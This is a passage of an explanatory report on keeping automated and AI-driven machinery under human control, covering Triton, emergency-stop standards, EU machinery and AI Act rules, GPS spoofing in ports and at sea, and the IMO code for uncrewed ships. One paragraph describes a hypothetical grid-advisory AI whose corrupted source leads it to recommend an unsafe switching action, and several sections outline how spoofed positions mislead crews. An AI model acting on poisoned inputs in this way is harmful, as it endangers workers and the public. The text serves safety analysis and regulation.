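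An independent check would need its own path from the machine to the person or the shutdown system, such as a vibration sensor wired directly to a trip or a meter that measures the motors' power use on a separate network. A detector can also catch replayed readings when they don't respond to current commands, as the residual detector in Tadj's simulated plant did.

### Triton: interference with the shutdown system

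In 2017, intruders reached the shutdown controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. FireEye, a security company that investigated, named the malware Triton. The controllers detected an inconsistency during the interference and shut down part of the plant, so staff faced a shutdown that no dangerous condition in the process could explain. An earlier shutdown that June had looked like an equipment fault, and investigators found the intrusion only after the second one in August.

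Nobody was hurt, and the default of shutting down when an internal check fails worked well. But the outcome could have been much worse if the interference had left the controllers running but unable to respond to danger. Operators might then have taken more risks because they trusted a shutdown system that no longer worked. Voting among the processors would not have helped, because processors running the same altered program can all give the same wrong answer.

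Triton weakens the assumption that a safety system should have final control simply because it is separate, since that separation also has to be maintained. Controllers of this type have a physical key switch that can block changes to their program, but the manufacturer, Schneider Electric, reported that the switch had been left in the position that allows changes. This was in effect a permanent bypass that nobody had to approve. A relief valve has no program to alter, which is a good reason to keep mechanical protection even where the electronics are excellent.

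### Emergency stops

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, gives the stop function priority over all other functions in every operating mode. The emergency stop button's signal normally travels through a dedicated safety circuit that can cut power to the motors without relying on the main controller, which may have failed.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires stop controls to have priority over start controls. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop buttons. Once someone presses an emergency stop, it must stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it permits a restart but must not restart the machine by itself.

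The regulation also describes emergency stops as "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A worker has to notice the danger and reach the button, and many machines can cause an injury before then. The regulation does not require an emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.

Some machines are not safe when they suddenly lose power. A robot with a vacuum gripper, for example, may drop its load. Machine builders therefore distinguish between cutting the power at once and braking under power before cutting it. ISO 13850 allows either for an emergency stop. Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements. Loads on lifting machinery must not fall even if the power fails completely.

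### Robots that share space with people

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. The 2025 edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, includes earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

One method in the standard keeps a minimum distance between the person and the moving robot. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second, and the scanner and arm together take half a second to stop the arm. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm moves 0.3 metres towards the person while stopping and the scanner may be wrong by 0.1 metres, the stop must begin when they are 1.2 metres apart. If a fault makes the scanner report the person half a metre too far away, the stop will begin at 0.7 metres,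 which is too late.

The scanner's signal should therefore go to the safety circuit, not only to the software that plans the arm's movements, and the scanner must check itself for faults. The Machinery Regulation requires that if part of a protective device fails or is missing, the moving parts stop or cannot start. This requirement works well for failures the device can detect, such as a dead laser, but less well when the scanner measures a distance wrongly and does not detect the error.

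Mobile robots need the same protection wherever they go, so a scanner fixed to one doorway is not enough. For autonomous mobile machines, the Machinery Regulation provides for a supervisor who can start or stop the machine remotely or send it to a safe position. The supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement. A manufacturer can't guarantee that with one position sensor, so in practice the rule strongly favors adding an independent source of position data.

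AI makes it harder to specify what the protection has to prevent. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a stable controller may faithfully carry out an unsafe goal, and that the same command can have different physical consequences depending on the machine's state. Lowering an arm is harmless over an empty table but can injure someone whose hand is underneath. A conventional speed limit or scanner can reduce the harm whatever the goal is, but it can't detect whether the robot has picked up the wrong chemical.

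AI may also influence a plant without controlling any equipment. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that advises electricity-grid operators. After someone corrupts one of its sources, it recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with procedure, and a hurried operator, who has the last word, approves it. Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting such an assistant's permissions and connections, requiring human approval and providing a way to undo its actions. For a switching action that could endanger people, I would add an independent interlock, because human approval fails in their example.

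### What EU law says about corrupted data

According to IBF Solutions, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its section on protection against corruption requires manufacturers to identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device must not create a hazard. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its safety software, legitimate or not.

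The rules also require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and a lost wireless connection must not be dangerous. A machine whose behaviour can change through learning must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.

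These rules would make an attack like Triton harder to carry out and easier to investigate. The section on corruption is less specific about a working sensor that sends false data because of fog or dirt. Such errors fall under the broader duty to withstand "intended and unintended external influences", so the manufacturer decides in its risk assessment how much fog or dirt to expect.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

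The current text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both their own and those in their surroundings. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but does not require them. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* reproduces the Act's example of a fail-safe plan, a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when it detects certain anomalies or when the system leaves its set limits.

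*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when and how these articles apply. According to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, the AI Act would have applied its high-risk requirements directly to machinery. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead.

| High-risk AI system | Source of the oversight and robustness rules | Date |
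|---|---|---|
| Safety component in electricity, gas or water supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs third-party approval | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine, or a machine that is itself a high-risk AI system | Machinery Regulation, after amendment | By 2 August 2028 |

Until the amendment applies, the Machinery Regulation's existing rules cover AI in machines. EUROGIP notes that harmonised standards on AI for machinery are not yet available, but that the essential safety requirements still apply in full.

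The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety function" to functions meant to prevent or reduce risk. Software that only improves a plant's efficiency has no such function. However, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. An AI program that sets furnace temperatures to save fuel could therefore count as one, although its maker might argue that the independent shutdown system removes the danger.

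### Does a stop button provide effective oversight?

In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The same objection applies to a duty to provide a stop button, because a misled operator has no reason to press it. The Texas City operator, for example, had the power to stop the feed, but for three hours the level appeared to be falling.

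Article 14 of the Act requires effective oversight, and the stop function is only one item in its list. A system that leaves people unable to detect anomalies fails to meet another item, however good its stop function is. The Texas City control board would have done badly on that item, because it displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not compare them.

I find the reply convincing as a reading of the law, but it leaves two gaps. Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret the system's output correctly, but it doesn't require that they have an independent source for checking its input. An operator could therefore interpret a false level reading correctly and still be wrong about the actual level. Being aware of automation bias doesn't give the operator the missing information either.

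The Omnibus leaves the second gap. The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission does not have to carry that duty over into the Machinery Regulation, which is mainly addressed to manufacturers. For AI in machines, staffing and training will therefore depend more on workplace safety law.

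Much will depend on how inspectors test for compliance. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), standards for testing human oversight are still being developed. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but a better test would feed a false but plausible level reading to a simulated plant and measure how often operators stop the plant before the tank overflows.

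## Who has the last word in an automated port or on an uncrewed ship?

In an automated port, a worker beside a machine can usually stop it, and so can the machine's own safety scanner, whatever the control room has ordered. Restarting it takes more authority. Under an international code that took effect in July 2026, a human master has the last word on an uncrewed ship, even if the master works from an office on land. Governments don't have to apply the code yet.

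A false position is easier to handle in a port than at sea, because a stopped carrier is usually safe and someone nearby may be able to see where it is. A ship drifts after its engine stops, and a master on land sees only what the ship transmits.

### Machines and people in a container terminal

Software called the terminal operating system assigns each container a place and issues the jobs for moving it. A quay crane lifts the container off the ship. A remote operator often guides the part of the lift above the deck because the ship moves. A driverless carrier takes the container to the yard, where a yard crane stacks it. When a lorry comes to collect it, a remote operator may guide the last part of the lift by camera because the lorry driver is close by.

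Terminals differ, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Equipment | What fixes its position | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Quay crane | Rails, sensors that count wheel turns, lasers, sometimes satellites | Remote operator, buttons on the crane, collision sensors |
| Yard crane | The same on rails; often satellites if it runs on tyres | Remote operator, buttons on the crane, a gate that someone opens |
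| Driverless carrier | Some mix of satellites, ground markers, lidar and wheel sensors | Its safety scanner, a button on its side, the control room, a gate |
| Terminal operating system | Nothing; it records what the machines report | It can withhold new jobs, but it is not a safety stop |

The terminal operating system's records can stay wrong long after a satellite signal recovers. Suppose a yard crane on tyres steers by a satellite position that is wrong by 30 metres. A 40-foot container is about 12 metres long, so the crane might put one down two or three places from where the software records it. Stopping the crane prevents further mistakes but doesn't correct the earlier ones. If the terminal makes 300 moves an hour and the error affects every move for 20 minutes, staff have 100 containers to check.

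Some terminals avoid this problem by guiding their carriers without satellites. The ECT Delta terminal in Rotterdam opened in 1993 with driverless carriers that followed transponders buried in the ground, and carriers at Shanghai's automated Yangshan terminal, which opened in 2017, read magnetic markers. But adding a new route to such a system may mean digging up the yard.

Few other substitutes are precise enough. Scott explains that cranes and straddle carriers need a position accurate to centimetres. Inertial sensors drift too much to provide that for long, and eLoran, a land-based long-range radio system, is too coarse. Scott suggests local systems that use optical sensors, radio tags or nearby ground transmitters. In *When GPS fails*, Shirley and Goward (2026) report that a minority of ports are exploring or installing ground transmitters for container work.

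### What interference has done to ports and shipping

Jamming tends to stop port equipment, while spoofing can send it to the wrong place.

The best-known port case involved a loss of position. According to Scott, Brett Rouzer of the US Coast Guard told a public meeting in early 2015 that a GPS disruption at a major East Coast terminal had lasted more than seven hours. Two quay cranes stopped and two others worked less well. Rouzer did not say what caused the disruption or whether anyone had meant to affect the terminal, and Scott suspects that nobody had. Thieves sometimes hide jammers in containers with stolen cars to block the cars' trackers, and a jammer affects every nearby receiver.

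The length of that disruption suggests that staff had trouble finding the source. Scott recommends putting detectors at the terminal gates, which every lorry and train has to pass, and on straddle carriers, which could locate a stationary jammer as they move around the yard.

In October 2021, UHU Technologies offered to use three detection systems to monitor GPS interference at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, and initially selected three container terminals. RNT Foundation's *LA / Long Beach Port GPS Jamming Story* (2026) reports a consistent pattern of interference, which led to closer monitoring at the entrance of one busy terminal. Several of the cases were deliberate and one was accidental. The report is useful evidence that interference reaches working terminals, but it gives no figure for lost working time, and UHU is one of the foundation's supporters.

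A wider disturbance affected the approach to the same ports on 29 January 2026. Within an hour, seven ships radioed the traffic service to report GPS outages. Haley and Goward found that the broadcast positions of at least seven ships had jumped. A container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots and a tanker 30, and one ship stopped broadcasting for nearly an hour. The affected area was more than 100 miles across, but the largest jumps lasted only minutes, the night was clear and every ship reached port safely. According to the harbour safety committee's minutes, the likely cause was a GPS test.

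A simple speed limit in software could have rejected the container ship's 100 knots, but not a slow drift.

War has caused interference on a much larger scale. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman had their navigation disrupted in March 2026. GPS also synchronises ships' clocks and supports their radar, so interference can degrade equipment that a crew might use to check the ship's position. Receiving signals from several satellite systems is not enough protection. In an advisory note on earlier interference in the region, JMIC (2025), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, reported disruption to charts, radar plotting and distress equipment that drew positions from GPS, Galileo and GLONASS.

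These cases don't show how often spoofing moves port equipment by a few metres, because an error that small may go unnoticed. Shirley and Goward argue that the danger to ports is plausible, but acknowledge that the effects of spoofing are less well documented in ports than in aviation.

### A yard carrier with three sources of position

A carrier that gets its position from several sources can keep working through some of this interference. Suppose it has a satellite receiver, a reader for markers buried every 20 metres, and a lidar that compares the surroundings with a stored map. Wheel sensors track its position between markers. As before, a separate safety scanner is wired directly to the brakes.

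The carrier is really 100 metres along its lane. It should respond to different readings as follows:

| Satellite | Markers and wheels | Lidar | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 100 m | 100 m | Ignore the satellite position, slow down, finish the move and keep out of walking areas |
| 130 m | 100 m | 115 m | Stop, because no two sources agree |
| 130 m | 100 m | 130 m | Stop, because the satellite receiver and the lidar may share an error |

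In the first case, the carrier has lost its margin for a second fault, so it should stop if the two remaining sources diverge.

The last case is the most dangerous because a majority vote would reject the only correct source. Container stacks look alike, so if the lidar software starts its search of the map from the satellite position, it may match the real stacks to similar ones 30 metres away. The satellite and lidar positions would then count as two votes, even though both depend on the satellite signal. Designers can reduce this risk by starting the search from the last marker and matching fixed posts instead of containers, which are often moved.

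A missing marker is less serious than a false position. If the wheel sensors are wrong by up to 2%, the error can reach 0.4 metres by the next marker and 0.8 metres by the one after that. With a tolerance of 1 metre, the carrier can pass one missing marker but has to stop within 10 metres of a second. Stopping from 20 kilometres an hour takes about 10.5 metres, so the carrier should slow down after the first missing marker.

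The operator could undo all of this if their screen shows only the satellite position. They would see a carrier stopped in a plausible place for no apparent reason, and might order it to continue. Something similar happened when the ship Rosco Poplar nearly ran aground on the Great Barrier Reef. ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* reports that a traffic operator on land saw an unusual grounding alert associated with the ship's GPS malfunction and judged it erroneous. As a result, nobody promptly told the pilot and crew that the ship appeared to be close to a reef. The traffic operator had good reason to doubt the ship's exact position, but should still have passed on the warning.

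Like a driverless car, the carrier should immediately obey an order to stop but treat an order to resume as a request. Before the carrier moves, the system could require the operator to look through its camera and type in the lane number painted on the ground. This takes longer than pressing "OK", but it makes the operator look at evidence that doesn't come from the satellite receiver. If no number is visible, someone has to go to the carrier and look.

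### How much of the terminal should stop?

Stopping one carrier is enough if only that carrier has a fault, but if interference has shifted the whole fleet's position readings by 30 metres, every other carrier will keep driving with the same error.

Suppose a terminal has 60 carriers in six fenced zones, and each carrier makes five moves an hour:

| Stop | Suitable cause | Who or what should be able to order it | Moves lost in ten minutes |
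|---|---|---|---|
| Local | An obstacle or a fault in one carrier | The carrier, anyone at its button, the control room | About 1 |
| Zone | A person entering, or a danger confined to the zone | An opened gate, anyone at a zone button, the control room | About 8 |
| Whole terminal | A shared position error that the carriers can't work around | The control-room supervisor, or software that compares carriers | 50 |

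These figures leave out carriers queuing behind a stopped one and cranes waiting for them, so a local stop in a busy lane could be much more expensive than it looks.

The timing of alarms can help the control room tell a local fault from a shared one. If each satellite receiver develops its own fault once in 1,000 hours, the fleet has one about every 17 hours. The chance that another carrier develops an unrelated fault within a minute of the first is about one in 1,000, so such a coincidence should happen about once in two years. If interference reaches the terminal more often than that, two alarms within a minute are more likely to have a shared cause. The control room should then distrust satellite positions across the terminal without waiting for a third alarm.

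Carriers that can still read their markers could slow down and continue without satellites, so slowing the whole terminal may be better than stopping it. A supervisor may also hesitate to give an order that loses 50 moves, which is a good reason to let carriers and workers make smaller stops without approval.

A zone stop is most useful when someone has to go in and recover a carrier. The worker could take a key from the gate, and the zone couldn't restart without it. The control room then can't restart the carriers by mistake while the worker is among them, whatever its map shows.

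### The 2013 yacht experiment

At sea, the false position may look just as convincing, but there is rarely anyone nearby to notice. In June 2013, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas tested this on a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, on its way from Monaco to Rhodes. According to UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea*, the team, on board by invitation, wanted to measure how difficult it was to spoof a ship and how easily the bridge equipment could detect it.

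The false GPS signals triggered no alarm. They made the yacht appear to have left its route, so the crew corrected its course, and each correction took it further from the route. The yacht was left on a parallel track hundreds of metres away. The electronic chart showed a straight line, although Humphreys said that "the ship actually turned and we could all feel it".

A crew can check the GPS against the compass, but a small difference between a ship's heading and its route is ambiguous at sea. For example, a yacht travelling at 15 knots and pointing 3 degrees off its route moves 300 metres sideways in about 12 minutes. The compass would show the 3 degrees, but the yacht would also have to point about 3 degrees to one side to stay on its route in a cross-current of 0.8 knots. A crew could therefore attribute the difference to a current without suspecting the GPS.

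A better check compares sources that don't share a weakness. In Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, Scott recommends comparing GPS with inertial sensors, an atomic clock and eLoran. Tom Stansell, another specialist, suggests comparing the signals at two antennas, and Humphreys says autopilots should not rely on GPS alone.

One experiment on one yacht can't show how often a crew would be deceived. Bridge equipment may also have improved since 2013, but Humphreys said in 2026 that many ships still receive only the original civilian GPS signal.

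### What is known about MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off Jeddah in the Red Sea, without injuring anyone. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that two ship-tracking companies, Pole Star Global and Windward, blamed GPS interference. The day before the grounding, a British maritime security office had received several reports of hours-long GPS disruption in the Red Sea.

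The evidence in Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* (2025) is weaker than its headline. The article notes that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed spoofing and that the source of any interference was unknown. No official investigation has published a cause.

The tracking companies relied on AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their positions. AIS data can show that a ship was transmitting false positions, but not what the crew saw, whether they believed it or who was steering by it. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship broadcast a position about 80 kilometres inland before it ran aground. The crew would hardly have steered by that, but the interference could have misled them with a smaller error at another moment, or left them without a usable position near the shoals. They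 could also have made an unrelated mistake.

Sources disagree even on where the ship was coming from. Schuler says Sudan, while W.E. Cox's *New Casualty* (2025), a notice from a claims company, gives its last port as Port Said in Egypt. In Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* (2025), a shipping consultant says that the operator's schedule showed it coming from Malta. Pole Star attributes some of the ship's southern AIS positions to interference, so the reported departure from Sudan may itself come from false data. Investigators would need the ship's own recordings, radar data and the crew's evidence to settle the cause of the grounding.

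JMIC later advised crews in the region not to rely entirely on electronic navigation or the autopilot, and to check their position by traditional means near the coast. An uncrewed ship has nobody on board to take a bearing on a lighthouse, so its designers have to provide that check with cameras, radar or some other independent source.

### The master's authority on an uncrewed ship

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), the code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

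Few ships sail autonomously so far, but trials are increasing. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) names the Zhi Fei as the first ship to complete a container voyage autonomously from end to end. Japan has a trial programme with four ships and two remote centres.

Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), every ship should have one human master at any given time. The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation in every mode and should have the means to intervene. Software may plan the voyage, but it should not use or change the plan without the master's approval.

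The master may work on the ship or in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. This rule is mainly for the safety of the people on board, and it also lets the master observe the ship directly. The people on the yacht felt it turn, while a master in a remote centre would need motion sensors and a display that compared their readings with the chart.

The code's override should be simple, take effect immediately and be independent of the system it controls. Several people in a port may be able to stop the same carrier, but only one location should control an uncrewed ship at a time, so that two people don't steer against each other. Both the ship and the centre should show which location has control. At a handover, the new master should have enough time and information to understand the situation before taking command.

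In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), a legal analysis of a late draft of the code, Friedman sees a contradiction in calling a function autonomous if a human always has to oversee it. The final text resolves much of this legal problem by defining "autonomous" as able to act without human intervention under specified conditions, so software can steer while a person keeps the right to take over.

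Under the code, remote operators should always be able and ready to take over without risk to the task. The experiments on takeover times give little reason to expect this of a person who has not been watching the ship, especially if interference affects several ships at once. The code treats an abnormal situation on more than one ship as an alarm, and it may require a new review when a centre adds a second ship. But it leaves safe staffing levels to the authorities that approve each ship and centre.

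### When navigation or the link fails

Every uncrewed ship should have an operational envelope, a description of the conditions in which it can work safely. If one system fails but the ship remains within its envelope, the ship may continue in a degraded state. If the ship leaves its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested, and alert the master and operators. If the fallback can't contain the problem, a contingency plan takes effect.

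| Failure | What the code calls for |
|---|---|
| The navigation system fails | Another means of operating the ship safely |
| One part of the communication link fails | Enough capacity for the link to carry on |
| The link degrades or drops out | Measures to deal with it, including a fallback state when necessary |
| An intruder compromises the remote centre | A separate way to cut off its control; fallback, or control from a secure location |

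The code does not specify which fallback to use, because what is safe depends on where the ship is. At 12 knots a ship covers about 370 metres a minute, so one that loses its link in a narrow channel can't wait long for a reply. A ship that holds its position by satellite will follow any error in the satellite data, and could drift towards rocks while its screen shows it standing still. Anchoring avoids relying on satellite data if the water is suitable, and the code calls for anchors that the ship or a remote operator can release in a fallback.

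A compromised remote centre is a rare case in which the ship should refuse orders that appear to come from its own master. Under the code, the centre should regain control only after someone confirms it is secure. This is a sensible limit on human authority, but it depends on detecting intrusions correctly. If the ship mistakes a harmless network fault for an intrusion, it may refuse orders from its real master, who is trying to prevent a collision.

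The largest gap is a false position that looks normal. The ship goes into fallback when it detects that it has left its envelope, but the yacht's instruments detected nothing. For fires, the code specifically requires independent means of detection and confirmation. The navigation chapter requires the system to monitor all information necessary for safe navigation, but it doesn't require an independent check of position. A designer might still add one to satisfy the code's general rules on redundancy, or its requirement to consider events that affect several systems at once.

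Regulators can use the code to look for this weakness before they approve a ship. Its testing plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, so a regulator could ask for a trial in which the reported position shifts slowly while the true course changes. The trial should measure whether the ship's systems or the remote master detects the false position, and how far the ship has moved by then.

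IMO also plans an experience-building phase before it makes the code mandatory. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, delegates put off until that phase a proposal on how humans and automation interact. One delegation argued there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as part of a ship's bridge, and others said the code did not yet deal adequately with connectivity. IMO scheduled work for December 2026 on a framework for the phase.
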